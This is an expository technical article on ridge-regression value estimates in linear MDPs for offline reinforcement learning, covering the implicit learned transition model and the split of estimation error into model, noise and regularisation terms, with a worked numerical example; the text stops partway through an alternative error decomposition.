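# Error decomposition and confidence bounds for ridge-regression value estimates in linear MDPs with learned transition models

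## What is being estimated, and from what data?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose sequences of actions to accumulate reward over time. Usually the learner acts, observes the result and acts again. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must choose a rule for acting using only a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of human driving. If it overestimates an action's value, it cannot correct the error by trying the action.

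Many offline methods rest on an estimate of value, the total reward that follows a given state and action. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, is among the simplest ways to get one. In linear Markov decision processes, the error of the ridge estimate splits exactly into parts, and bounds on those parts show at which states and actions the estimate is reliable. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, derived the main bounds for a learner that gathers its own data. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended them to fixed datasets. The set-up is still used in recent work. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) applies the same regression to objectives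 that weigh risk as well as average reward, and *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) applies it to datasets in which only some of the rewards are known.

### Decision processes and values

A finite-horizon Markov decision process (MDP) describes an episode of H steps, where H is the horizon. At step h, the environment is in a state s and the agent takes an action a. The agent then receives a reward between 0 and 1 with mean r_h(s,a), and the environment moves to a next state s' drawn from the distribution P_h(·|s,a). In a medical example from *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), the state is a patient's vital signs and the action is a treatment. "Markov" means that the distribution of the next state depends on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Rewards and transition distributions may change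 from step to step.

A policy π is a rule for acting: π_h(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s at step h. Its value function is the expected reward from step h to the end of the episode,

V_h^π(s) = E_π[ r_h(s_h,a_h) + … + r_H(s_H,a_H) | s_h = s ],

and its action-value function Q_h^π(s,a) is the same expectation with the first action also fixed at a. Since each reward is at most 1, both lie between 0 and H−h+1. After the last step nothing remains to collect, so V_{H+1}^π = 0.

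The Bellman operator B_h links one step to the next. It takes any function V of the next state and returns a function of the present state and action:

(B_h V)(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + E[ V(s') | s, a ].

This output is the Bellman backup of V. The values of a policy satisfy Q_h^π = B_h V_{h+1}^π, and V_h^π(s) is the average of Q_h^π(s,a) over the actions that π takes in s. For the optimal policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average. Someone who knew P_h and r_h could therefore compute every value exactly by working backward from step H to step 1.

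The offline learner knows neither. At step h it already has an estimate V̂_{h+1} of the next step's value, and it uses regression to estimate the backup B_h V̂_{h+1} rather than the true value function. This backup is well defined even if V̂_{h+1} is badly wrong, so the error made at step h can be studied separately from the error in V̂_{h+1}.

### The dataset

The data consist of K trajectories, each a full episode of H steps. At step h, trajectory τ contains a state s_h^τ, an action a_h^τ, a reward r_h^τ and a next state s_{h+1}^τ, so the data contain K transitions for each step.

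Jin, Yang and Wang place one condition on these data, which they call compliance. For each step h and trajectory τ, the reward and next state must follow the true reward and transition laws at (s_h^τ, a_h^τ), conditional on the step-h states and actions of trajectories 1 to τ and the step-h rewards and next states of trajectories 1 to τ−1. Earlier trajectories may influence which state and action occur, but given that state and action, they may not influence the reward or next state.

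This condition restricts how the environment responds, not how actions are chosen. The data can come from an experimenter who follows one fixed policy, one who improves the policy after each trajectory, or even an adversary who deliberately picks unhelpful actions. The trajectories need not be independent. The condition does exclude a hidden influence on both action and outcome. Suppose doctors give a strong drug mainly to patients with a symptom that the records omit. Among patients with the same recorded state, those on the drug are sicker, so their recorded next states do not follow the distribution that would hold if the drug went to a typical patient in that state. Dropping trajectories because they ended badly also breaks the condition.

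A compliant dataset may still be uninformative. If the experimenter took the same action every time, the data may contain no information about the alternatives. Older theory often required the data to cover a wide range of states and actions, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that this requirement may not hold in practice. Jin, Yang and Wang drop the requirement and give an error bound that depends on the quality of the data.

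### Linear structure

With few states and actions, a learner could average the outcomes at each state-action pair separately, but this quickly fails as the problem grows. In the lecture slides *Linear Function Approximation*, Jamieson puts the number of possible Atari game states at around 10 to the power 60,000, and no dataset visits more than a tiny fraction of them. The learner therefore needs to use data from one pair to inform estimates at others.

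A linear MDP provides it through a known feature map φ, which assigns to each pair (s,a) a vector of d numbers. The assumption is that for each step h there are an unknown vector θ_h and a vector μ_h of d unknown signed measures over states (measures that may take negative values) such that

P_h(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀμ_h(s') and r_h(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ_h.

The usual scaling is ‖φ(s,a)‖ ≤ 1 for every state-action pair, with ‖θ_h‖ and ‖μ_h(S)‖ at most √d, where S is the set of states. A simple example is a mixture of d unknown base transition laws, where φ(s,a) lists the known proportions in which the pair (s,a) mixes them. Pairs with similar proportions then have similar transition laws, even if their states are otherwise different.

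The reason to assume this much is a two-line calculation. For any bounded function V,

(B_h V)(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ_h + ∫ V(s') φ(s,a)ᵀdμ_h(s')

= φ(s,a)ᵀw, where w = θ_h + ∫ V dμ_h.

The feature vector does not depend on s', so it comes out of the integral, leaving a single vector of d coefficients. V itself need not be linear. Brantley and Kakade stress this point in their course slides, *Linear MDPs*, because the estimates that algorithms back up involve a maximum over actions, a cap at the largest possible value and often an added uncertainty term. The backup is still exactly linear, so the learner faces a correctly specified linear regression at every step.

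The size of w matters because the ridge penalty pulls coefficients towards zero, and the resulting bias grows with the length of the true vector. If V takes values between 0 and H, then

‖w‖ ≤ ‖θ_h‖ + ‖∫ V dμ_h‖ ≤ √d + H√d ≤ 2H√d.

The factor 2 is unnecessary because an estimate of the next step's value never needs to exceed H−1. With that range, the same argument gives H√d, which Jin, Yang and Wang use in their proof.

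The second inequality depends on how ‖μ_h(S)‖ is interpreted. It uses the bound ‖∫ f dμ_h‖ ≤ √d for every function f with values between −1 and 1, which is how Brantley and Kakade state the condition. A bound on total mass alone would not be enough, because the positive and negative parts of a signed measure can cancel. Jin, Yang and Wang instead define ‖μ_h(S)‖ as the integral of ‖μ_h(s')‖ over next states. Bounding that integral by √d is sufficient but stricter than necessary. For example, with d states, one action each, and dynamics that permute the states, the integral equals d, which exceeds √d when d > 1. The weaker condition covers this case and is the better one to adopt.

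Tabular problems, which have finitely many states and actions, fit the definition through one-hot features. Let d be the number of state-action pairs, and let φ(s,a) have a 1 in the position for (s,a) and 0 elsewhere. Both equations then hold if the corresponding entry of μ_h(s') is P_h(s'|s,a) and that of θ_h is r_h(s,a). The √d also comes from the tabular case, as *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) explains. There, ∫ f dμ_h is a vector of d averages of f, each at most 1 in size, so its Euclidean length is at most √d.

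Jamieson compares two assumptions weaker than linear transitions. The first is that the optimal action-value function is linear in φ. Under that assumption alone, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially, as 2 to the power min(d,H). The second, Bellman completeness, is that the backup of every linear function is also linear, which is enough for regression when a simulator can supply data at any chosen state-action pair. Assuming linear transitions is stronger than assuming Bellman completeness, but perhaps not by much. Jin et al. (2019) proved that, with finitely many states and at least two actions with different features in each, backups under every policy keep linear functions linear only if the transition law is linear in φ.

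The assumption also constrains the features. Probabilities sum to one, so φ(s,a)ᵀμ_h(S) = 1 for every state-action pair, and all feature vectors must lie in a common hyperplane. *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (2022) also derives a minimum length for these vectors, ‖φ(s,a)‖ ≥ 1/√d, from the norm condition. Features taken from a neural network need not satisfy these constraints, and Steier warns that applying linear-MDP bounds to them can produce misleading confidence.

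### Ridge regression, one step at a time

Write φ^τ for φ(s_h^τ, a_h^τ). At step h the learner forms a target for each trajectory, y^τ = r_h^τ + V̂_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^τ), which is the observed reward plus the estimated value of the state that actually came next. If V̂_{h+1} is a fixed function, the mean of this target given the state and action is exactly the backup (B_h V̂_{h+1})(s_h^τ, a_h^τ). The target is therefore a noisy observation of φᵀw, and the learner estimates w by minimising

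Σ_τ (y^τ − φ^τᵀw)² + λ‖w‖²

for some λ > 0. Setting the gradient to zero gives a linear system with the solution

ŵ_h = Λ_h⁻¹ Σ_τ φ^τ ( r_h^τ + V̂_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^τ) ), where Λ_h = Σ_τ φ^τφ^τᵀ + λI.

The matrix Λ_h is the regularised feature covariance. The term λI makes it invertible, even when there are fewer trajectories than features or the data miss some feature directions. The estimate of the backup at any state-action pair, visited or not, is φ(s,a)ᵀŵ_h.

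Least-squares value iteration chains these regressions together. It starts from V̂_{H+1} = 0, so the targets at step H are the observed rewards, and the regression gives ŵ_H. The learner clips φ(s,a)ᵀŵ_H to [0, 1] and takes the maximum over actions to get V̂_H. It uses V̂_H to form the targets at step H−1, where it clips to [0, 2], and so on back to step 1. To evaluate a given policy, the learner replaces the maximum with the policy's average over actions. Pessimistic versions subtract a measure of uncertainty from φᵀŵ_h before clipping. The regressions use V̂_{h+1} only at the K next states in the data, so the computation needed to fit them does not depend on the size of the state space.

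V̂_{h+1} depends on the same trajectories that supply the targets at step h. The statement about the mean of the target treats V̂_{h+1} as a fixed function, so it does not automatically hold.

### How much data lies behind an estimate

The matrix Λ_h also measures how well the data support an estimate at a given pair. The measure is the elliptical norm of the feature vector,

‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} = (φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)^{1/2}.

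In the tabular case, the features are one-hot, so each product φ^τφ^τᵀ adds 1 to a single diagonal entry of Λ_h. The matrix is therefore diagonal, and its entry for (s,a) is N+λ, where N is the number of times that pair appears in the data at step h. The ridge estimate for the pair is the sum of its observed targets divided by N+λ, which is their average shrunk towards zero. The elliptical norm is 1/√(N+λ), so it falls with N at the same rate as the error of an average. With λ = 1, the norm is 1 for a pair that never appears in the data and 0.1 for a pair that appears 99 times.

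For general features, Jin et al. (2019) interpret 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples in the direction φ. In the mixture model with two base laws and λ = 1, suppose the data contain 99 transitions from state-action pairs that follow only the first law and none from pairs that involve the second. At a pair that mixes the two equally, φ = (½, ½), the elliptical norm √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is about 0.50, or about four effective samples. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the second law. Adding 99 transitions from pairs that follow only the second law lowers the norm at the mixed pair to about 0.07, or 200 effective samples, although the dataset still contains no visit to that pair.

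Jin, Yang and Wang also give a Bayesian interpretation. If λ = 1, w has a standard Gaussian prior, and the noise is Gaussian with unit variance, then the posterior covariance of w is Λ⁻¹ and the elliptical norm is the posterior standard deviation of the prediction φᵀw.

Λ_h does not include rewards or next states, so two datasets with the same states and actions at step h have the same elliptical norms there, however noisy their outcomes and however long the horizon. The norm therefore ranks state-action pairs by how well the data support them, but it bounds the error only when multiplied by a factor that accounts for the scale of the values, the randomness of the next states and the bias from λ.

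## In what sense does ridge regression learn a transition model?

Least-squares value iteration implicitly estimates transition probabilities, although each step fits only the backup of one value function. Regressing the next state on the features gives the same estimate explicitly, and planning with it gives exactly the same values as regressing values directly.

### Regressing next states on features

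Suppose first that the state space is finite. Write δ_x for the vector that has a 1 in the position for state x and 0 elsewhere, so that δ_x with x = s_{h+1}^τ records where trajectory τ went after step h. Given the state and action, the mean of this vector is the list of true transition probabilities. In a linear MDP each of those probabilities is linear in φ, so a linear regression of the indicators on φ is correctly specified. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, estimate the transition law with this kind of regression. At step h it chooses the d × |S| matrix M that minimises

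Σ_τ ‖δ_{s_{h+1}^τ} − Mᵀφ^τ‖² + λ‖M‖_F²,

where ‖M‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The problem splits into |S| ridge regressions, one for each possible next state, and all of them use the same matrix Λ_h. Together their solutions give the learned transition model

P̂_h(·|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀΛ_h⁻¹ Σ_τ φ^τ δ_{s_{h+1}^τ} = Σ_τ c_τ(s,a) δ_{s_{h+1}^τ}, where c_τ(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ^τ.

The model is therefore a weighted sum of the next states in the data. The weight c_τ(s,a) depends on the features of the two pairs and on Λ_h, but not on the observed next states. In the tabular case it is 1/(N+λ) if trajectory τ visited (s,a) and 0 otherwise, so P̂_h is the table of observed frequencies, slightly shrunk. The formula also works for an infinite state space if δ_x is a unit point mass at x, which is how Jin and colleagues define P̂_h.

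### Two routes to the same estimate

To plan with P̂_h, the learner takes the expectation of a value function V under it:

(P̂_hV)(s,a) = Σ_τ c_τ(s,a) V(s_{h+1}^τ) = φ(s,a)ᵀΛ_h⁻¹ Σ_τ φ^τ V(s_{h+1}^τ).

The right-hand side is the ridge prediction from regressing V(s_{h+1}^τ) on φ^τ. Now let r̂_h(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀΛ_h⁻¹ Σ_τ φ^τ r_h^τ be the ridge estimate of the reward. Setting V = V̂_{h+1} and adding the two gives

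φ(s,a)ᵀŵ_h = r̂_h(s,a) + (P̂_hV̂_{h+1})(s,a).

A model-based learner that fits P̂_h and then plans therefore computes the same value at every state-action pair as a model-free learner that regresses values without forming a model. The equality is algebraic, so it holds for any dataset and any V, including a V̂_{h+1} computed from the same trajectories, even if the true transitions are not linear in φ. It depends on the ridge solution being linear in the targets. If the model-based learner forced the entries of P̂_h to be nonnegative, or fitted them by maximum likelihood, the two methods would generally give different values.

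The equivalence also removes the need to store a matrix with d|S| entries. Lykouris and colleagues keep the observed transitions and compute P̂_hV from them when they need it. Computing it from n transitions takes on the order of d³ + nd² operations.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this learning a model. *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2023) remarks that model-based learning in linear MDPs "seems like a dead end" because the number of parameters is infinite. Jin and colleagues call their method model-free in the sense that no finite sample can establish that P̂_h is close to P_h in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If the next state has a continuous distribution, for example, P̂_h puts all its weight on at most K points, which have probability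 zero under P_h however large K is.

But planning requires only that P̂_hV be close to P_hV for the value functions that arise. Brantley and Kakade define P̂_h by its action on one function at a time and say that the algorithm never estimates the next-state distribution. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly defines two models as close if they give similar expectations for every value function the algorithm can produce. Its algorithm plans with the most favourable model within a certain distance of P̂_h, and coincides with the one that Jin and colleagues had described as model-free. The disagreement over whether ridge regression learns a model is therefore mostly about terminology. It learns a model that can accurately average particular functions even when its probabilities for individual states are useless.

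### Why the learned model is not a probability distribution

The weights c_τ can be negative. In the earlier mixture of two base laws with λ = 1, suppose the data contain 100 transitions from pairs that follow only the first law, 100 from pairs that mix the laws equally, and none from pairs that follow only the second. At a pair that follows only the second law, where φ = (0,1), each transition from the first group has weight −0.0094 and each from the mixed group has weight 0.0190. The group totals are −0.94 and 1.90. These weights are sensible because the second law equals twice the equal mixture minus the first law, but they can produce negative probabilities. If 12 transitions in the first group and 4 in the mixed group lead to some state, P̂_h assigns that state a probability of about −0.04.

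Nor do the weights have to sum to one. In a linear MDP the vector u = μ_h(S) satisfies φᵀu = 1 at every pair, so Σ_τ φ^τ = Σ_τ φ^τφ^τᵀu = (Λ_h − λI)u. The total mass of the learned model is therefore

Σ_τ c_τ(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀΛ_h⁻¹(Λ_h − λI)u = 1 − λφ(s,a)ᵀΛ_h⁻¹u.

The discrepancy comes only from the ridge penalty, not from the randomness of the next states. Since ‖u‖ ≤ √d, its size is at most √(λd)‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ_h⁻¹}, which is small wherever the data are plentiful. In the tabular case, the mass after N visits to a state-action pair is N/(N+λ). With λ = 1, this is 0.99 after 99 visits. The mass is zero at a pair that never appears, so the model predicts a next-step value of zero there, as if the episode had ended.

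With general features, the penalty can also make the total mass exceed one. If all 100 transitions come from pairs with φ = (¾,¼), the total mass is about 1.18 at (1,0) and 0.39 at (0,1). The data constrain the mass only along the direction (¾,¼), and the penalty determines the rest by shrinking the coefficient vectors.

The estimate therefore depends on the zero point of the value scale. Adding a constant b to V should raise its estimated expectation by b, but instead raises it by b times the total mass of the learned model. Subtracting a reference value from V before the regression limits this error. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) regresses V minus its value at the initial state, so the bound on the coefficients scales with the range of V rather than its magnitude.

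Negative weights have a more serious effect. Averaging under a true probability distribution never enlarges the greatest difference between two value functions. Under P̂_h, the difference can grow by a factor of up to Σ_τ |c_τ(s,a)|. To bound this factor, first add up the squared weights:

Σ_τ c_τ² = φᵀΛ_h⁻¹(Σ_τ φ^τφ^τᵀ)Λ_h⁻¹φ = φᵀΛ_h⁻¹(Λ_h − λI)Λ_h⁻¹φ ≤ ‖φ‖²_{Λ_h⁻¹}.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the absolute sum of K numbers is at most √K times the square root of their sum of squares. Hence

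Σ_τ |c_τ(s,a)| ≤ √K ‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ_h⁻¹}.

In the example with negative weights, the absolute sum is 2.85 and the bound is 3.08. More data of the same kind would not bring either number down to one, because √K grows as fast as the elliptical norm falls. Even over the pairs in the dataset, the bound guarantees only that the root-mean-square absolute sum is at most √d, since Σ_τ ‖φ^τ‖²_{Λ_h⁻¹} ≤ d. The bound can also be loose. Tabular weights are nonnegative and sum to less than one, so a tabular P̂_h never amplifies the function it is applied to, even though the bound √K‖φ‖_{Λ_h⁻¹} can be large.

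Where amplification occurs, it compounds over the backward recursion. A factor of 2.85 at each of ten steps would multiply an error by about 35,000. Cassel, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* that values can grow exponentially with the horizon for this reason. The clipping step in least-squares value iteration prevents this growth, but the resulting policy is no longer optimal for the learned model. Clipping can also introduce bias. Cassel and colleagues, who study learners that observe only the total reward of each episode, had to use a wider, symmetric range because the standard one distorted their reward estimates.

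### Other linear ways to learn a model

Three alternatives also fit a transition model by linear regression, but they use different targets and require different prior knowledge.

| What the regression fits | Target for each transition | Known in advance | Does the fit depend on V̂? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P̂_h, as above | Indicator of the next state | φ(s,a) | No |
| Transition core | Rescaled features of the next state | φ(s,a) and next-state features ψ(s') | No |
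| Mixture weights | Estimated value of the next state | d base transition models | Yes |
| Mean next state | The next-state vector itself | φ(s,a) and coordinates for the state | No |

**Transition core.** Yang and Wang (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Feature Space*, assume that P(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀM\*ψ(s'), where ψ(s') is a known vector of d' features of the next state. This is often called a bilinear MDP. The only unknown is the d × d' matrix M\*, which they call the transition core. Let K_ψ = Σ_{s'} ψ(s')ψ(s')ᵀ. Given the state and action, the mean of ψ(s')ᵀK_ψ⁻¹ is

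Σ_{s'} φᵀM\*ψ(s')ψ(s')ᵀK_ψ⁻¹ = φᵀM\*,

so this rescaled feature vector is the right regression target. The ridge solution, which Yang and Wang give for λ = 1, is

M̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ_τ φ^τψ(s'^τ)ᵀK_ψ⁻¹,

where s'^τ is the next state in transition τ. If ψ is one-hot, K_ψ is the identity and the fitted model is P̂ again. For other ψ, the model keeps the same weights c_τ but spreads each point mass over states with related features. Its prediction for V is Σ_τ c_τ(s,a)(ΠV)(s'^τ), where ΠV is the least-squares approximation of V by a linear function of ψ. Planning with the core therefore amounts to regressing ΠV instead of V. This loses nothing on average, because the true model gives V and ΠV the same expectation.

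When ψ is known, only the dd' entries of M\* are unknown, so Yang and Wang can bound the distance between M̂ and M\* without reference to any value function. However, knowing ψ is a strong assumption, and K_ψ involves a sum over every state, which they suggest approximating by random sampling.

Müller and Pacchiano (2022), in *Meta Learning MDPs with Linear Transition Models*, change the penalty to λ‖M − W‖_F², where W is a matrix estimated from related tasks. Where there is little data, the estimate then stays close to W instead of zero. If W is a valid transition core and constant functions are linear in ψ, the total predicted probability is exactly one for every state-action pair, although individual probabilities can still be negative.

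**Value-targeted regression.** In a linear mixture MDP, P(s'|s,a) = Σ_i α_i P_i(s'|s,a). The learner knows the d base models P_i but not the weights α_i, which are the same at every state-action pair. The mixture example used earlier has the opposite arrangement, with known proportions and unknown base laws. For a given V, let x_V(s,a) be the vector whose i-th entry is the expected value of V at the next state under P_i. Then (PV)(s,a) = x_V(s,a)ᵀα, and the learner can estimate α by minimising

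Σ_τ (V(s'^τ) − x_V(s^τ,a^τ)ᵀα)² + λ‖α‖².

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (Ayoub, Jia and colleagues, 2020) proposed this approach for a learner that gathers its own data and uses its past value estimates as V. The bilinear model is a special case with dd' weights. The method requires a way to compute x_V, and *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári, 2020) assumes that the learner can either integrate functions under each base model or sample from it. The base models can be signed, so the fitted mixture may not be a probability distribution either.

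In a linear mixture MDP, the fitted model depends on V̂. In a linear MDP, V enters only through the targets, so one P̂_h serves every V. In a linear mixture, V also enters the regressors x_V, so the matrix that the learner inverts, the estimate of α and the measure of data coverage all change with V. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026), which applies the method to fixed datasets followed by online learning, therefore analyses how the choice of offline value functions affects coverage. The targets need not be estimated values. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zhou and Gu, 2021), in which the learner explores before it sees any rewards, uses artificial value functions chosen to make the uncertainty at each visited state-action pair as large as possible.

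Value targets are appealing because the model need not describe details of the transitions that don't affect value. Ayoub and colleagues tested this in small tabular problems. In RiverSwim, a chain of three to five states in which the agent must swim against a current to reach the large reward, an agent that explored optimistically lost less reward during learning with value targets than with next-state targets. With simple random exploration, value targets did worse. The fitted model recovered the true next-state probabilities in only one of the two test environments. An offline learner cannot explore, so these results are weak evidence about which target is better for a fixed dataset.

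When the state is a list of numbers, such as positions and velocities, the learner can regress the next state on φ. The prediction is Σ_τ c_τ(s,a)s'^τ, the mean next state under P̂. It omits the spread around that mean, and V at the mean next state generally differs from the mean of V over next states. For example, a car that passes an obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability has an average position inside the obstacle. Unless V is linear in the coordinates, the learner must also model the noise, as many neural-network dynamics models do. If P̃ is such a separately trained model, P̃V̂ need not equal the result of regressing V̂ directly.

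## How does the error split into model, noise and regularisation terms?

The ridge estimate φᵀŵ can differ from the true value of a policy for three reasons. The next-step estimate V̂ may be wrong, the next states in the data may not represent the true transition law, and the ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients. In a linear MDP, the error is the sum of these three contributions. The formulas below concern a single step h and omit its index. V̂ and V^π denote the estimated and true values of the next state, and s'^τ is the next state in trajectory τ.

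### The error in one backup

It is easiest to begin with the error in estimating the backup BV̂, because this takes V̂ as given. For any function V of the next state, the noise in target τ is

ε_τ(V) = r^τ + V(s'^τ) − (BV)(s^τ,a^τ).

It is the sum of the reward noise, r^τ − r(s^τ,a^τ), and the transition noise, V(s'^τ) − (PV)(s^τ,a^τ). In a linear MDP the backup of V̂ is φᵀw with w = θ + ∫ V̂ dμ, so each regression target equals φ^τᵀw + ε_τ(V̂). Substituting this into the ridge solution gives

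ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σ_τ φ^τ(φ^τᵀw + ε_τ(V̂))

= Λ⁻¹(Λ − λI)w + Λ⁻¹ Σ_τ φ^τε_τ(V̂)

= w − λΛ⁻¹w + Λ⁻¹ Σ_τ φ^τε_τ(V̂).

Multiplying by φ(s,a)ᵀ and subtracting φ(s,a)ᵀw = (BV̂)(s,a) leaves the one-step identity:

φᵀŵ − (BV̂)(s,a) = Σ_τ c_τε_τ(V̂) − λφᵀΛ⁻¹w.

The weights c_τ = φᵀΛ⁻¹φ^τ also define the learned model P̂. Jin, Yang and Wang derive the same identity with the opposite sign, as truth minus estimate. They also define a "model evaluation error", BV̂ − Q̂, where Q̂ is the value after the algorithm subtracts its uncertainty penalty and clips the result. The identity here describes φᵀŵ before either operation.

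The proof uses the linearity of the backup and no probabilistic assumptions, so it holds for every dataset, every λ > 0 and every V̂, including one that the learner computed from the same trajectories. Probability is needed only to show that the noise term is small. The regularisation term is also well defined when several coefficient vectors represent the same backup. If w and w' give the same prediction at every state-action pair, their difference is orthogonal to every feature vector, so λφᵀΛ⁻¹(w − w') = φᵀ(w − w') = 0.

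The tabular case shows what the two terms do. At a pair with N visits, the identity becomes

estimate − (BV̂)(s,a) = N/(N+λ) × (average noise) − λ/(N+λ) × (BV̂)(s,a).

The penalty damps the noise and pulls the estimate towards zero. At a pair with no visits, the noise term is zero and the regularisation term is −(BV̂)(s,a), the entire value, so the decomposition counts a complete lack of data as regularisation error. The same happens with general features whenever φ(s,a) is orthogonal to all the feature vectors in the data.

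With general features, the regularisation term can also push the estimate up, so shrinking the coefficients does not guarantee conservative estimates. In the earlier example, the learned model had a total mass of 1.18 at (1,0). If rewards are zero and V̂ = 1 everywhere, the regularisation term at that point is +0.18.

### Why the model's error has only two sources

Suppose the learner knows the reward function and estimates only the expected next-step value. Its error is then (P̂ − P)V̂. Dropping the rewards from the derivation above gives

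((P̂ − P)V̂)(s,a) = Σ_τ c_τ[V̂(s'^τ) − (PV̂)(s^τ,a^τ)] − λφᵀΛ⁻¹ ∫ V̂ dμ.

Jin and colleagues explain this by placing another model between P̂ and P:

P̄(·|s,a) = Σ_τ c_τP(·|s^τ,a^τ).

P̄ is what the regression would return if each trajectory revealed the full distribution of its next state instead of a single draw. The difference (P̂ − P̄)V̂ is the noise term, and (P̄ − P)V̂ is the regularisation term. In their outline Jin and colleagues treat λ as small enough that P̄ and P are approximately equal. The exact difference follows from the linear form of P:

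P̄ = φᵀΛ⁻¹(Λ − λI)μ = P − λφᵀΛ⁻¹μ.

Linearity removes the need for a separate extrapolation term, even when the learner predicts at a pair it has never seen. The full next-state distributions at the sampled pairs would determine the distribution at any pair whose features lie in the span of the sampled pairs' features, and only the penalty would stop the regression from recovering it exactly. Poor coverage still affects the error through the two existing terms, either by making the weights c_τ large or by leaving the penalty to determine the estimate.

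### The error against a policy's true value

BV̂ is the correct target only if we take V̂ as given, but we usually want to estimate Q^π = BV^π, the true action value of some policy π.

The previous section showed that φᵀŵ = r̂ + P̂V̂, where r̂ is the ridge estimate of the reward. Adding and subtracting P̂V^π gives

φᵀŵ = (r̂ + P̂V^π) + P̂(V̂ − V^π).

The part in brackets is the estimate that ridge regression would have produced with V^π in its targets instead of V̂. The one-step identity holds for any function, so it applies to V^π. Let w^π = θ + ∫ V^π dμ, the coefficient vector for which Q^π = φᵀw^π. Then

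r̂ + P̂V^π − Q^π = Σ_τ c_τε_τ(V^π) − λφᵀΛ⁻¹w^π,

and therefore

φᵀŵ − Q^π(s,a) = (P̂(V̂ − V^π))(s,a) + Σ_τ c_τε_τ(V^π) − λφᵀΛ⁻¹w^π.

The terms on the right are the model, noise and regularisation terms. The model term is the next-step error V̂ − V^π averaged under the learned model P̂. Its name is slightly misleading, because the term is zero whenever V̂ = V^π, however inaccurate P̂ is. Errors in P̂ as an estimate of P appear in the noise and regularisation terms. They also affect the size of the model term by changing the weights on the next-step errors.

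At the last step of an episode, V̂ and V^π are both zero, so the model term vanishes and the noise comes only from the rewards.

### A worked example

This example has two features, λ = 1 and zero rewards at this step. The next state is either g, with true value 1, or b, with true value 0. The dataset has nine transitions from state-action pairs with features e₁ = (1,0) and one from a pair with features e₂ = (0,1). The true probability of reaching g is 0.6 from e₁ and 0.5 from e₂. In the data, seven of the nine e₁ transitions reach g, and the single e₂ transition reaches b. The learner's next-step estimates are V̂(g) = 0.8 and V̂(b) = 0.1. We want to find the value the learner assigns to a pair with features φ = (½,½).

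The covariance matrix Λ has diagonal entries 10 and 2, so each e₁ transition has weight 0.5/10 = 0.05 and the e₂ transition has weight 0.5/2 = 0.25. Summing the weights by next state gives the learned model at the query, shown here with the true model and the intermediate model P̄.

| Next state | True P | P̄ | Learned P̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.55 | 0.395 | 0.35 |
| b | 0.45 | 0.305 | 0.35 |
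| Total | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The estimate is 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.315. The true value is 0.55, so the error is −0.235. It splits as follows.

- **Model:** V̂ is too low by 0.2 at g and too high by 0.1 at b, so the term is 0.35 × (−0.2) + 0.35 × 0.1 = −0.035.
- **Noise:** The e₁ transitions reached g seven times against an expected 5.4, which contributes 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.08. The e₂ transition had an expected value of 0.5 and produced 0, which contributes 0.25 × (−0.5) = −0.125. The total is −0.045.
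- **Regularisation:** Here w^π = (0.6, 0.5), so the term is −(0.05 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5) = −0.155.

The table shows the noise and regularisation terms directly, because V^π is 1 at g and 0 at b. The penalty lowers the probability of g by 0.155 from P to P̄. The noise moves a further 0.045 of probability from g to b from P̄ to P̂.

About two-thirds of the error comes from regularisation, mostly in the e₂ direction, which has only one observation. The noise term is smaller, but it is the sum of two larger contributions that partly cancel. Its standard deviation over fresh draws of the next states, with the same state-action pairs, would be about 0.145.

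Removing the penalty would reduce the total error on this dataset, but not on average. With λ = 0 the regularisation term disappears, but the weight on the e₂ transition doubles to 0.5. The noise term grows to −0.161 and the model term becomes −0.017, for a total error of −0.178. If V̂ were exactly right, the root-mean-square error over fresh draws would be about 0.21 with λ = 1 and 0.26 with λ = 0, because the penalty introduces a bias of −0.155 but nearly halves the standard deviation of the noise.

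With many more transitions from both e₁ and e₂, the noise and regularisation terms would approach zero, but the model term would approach −0.065, the average of the next-step errors under the true probabilities. Data from this step cannot correct an error in V̂, because V̂ comes from the regressions at later steps.

### Carrying the next-step error through the true transitions

Jin and colleagues use a different split of the same error. The rewards in BV̂ and BV^π are the same, so BV̂ − Q^π = P(V̂ − V^π). Adding this to the one-step identity gives

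φᵀŵ − Q^π(s,a) = (P(V̂ − V^π))(s,a) + Σ_τ c_τε_τ(V̂) − λφᵀΛ⁻¹w.

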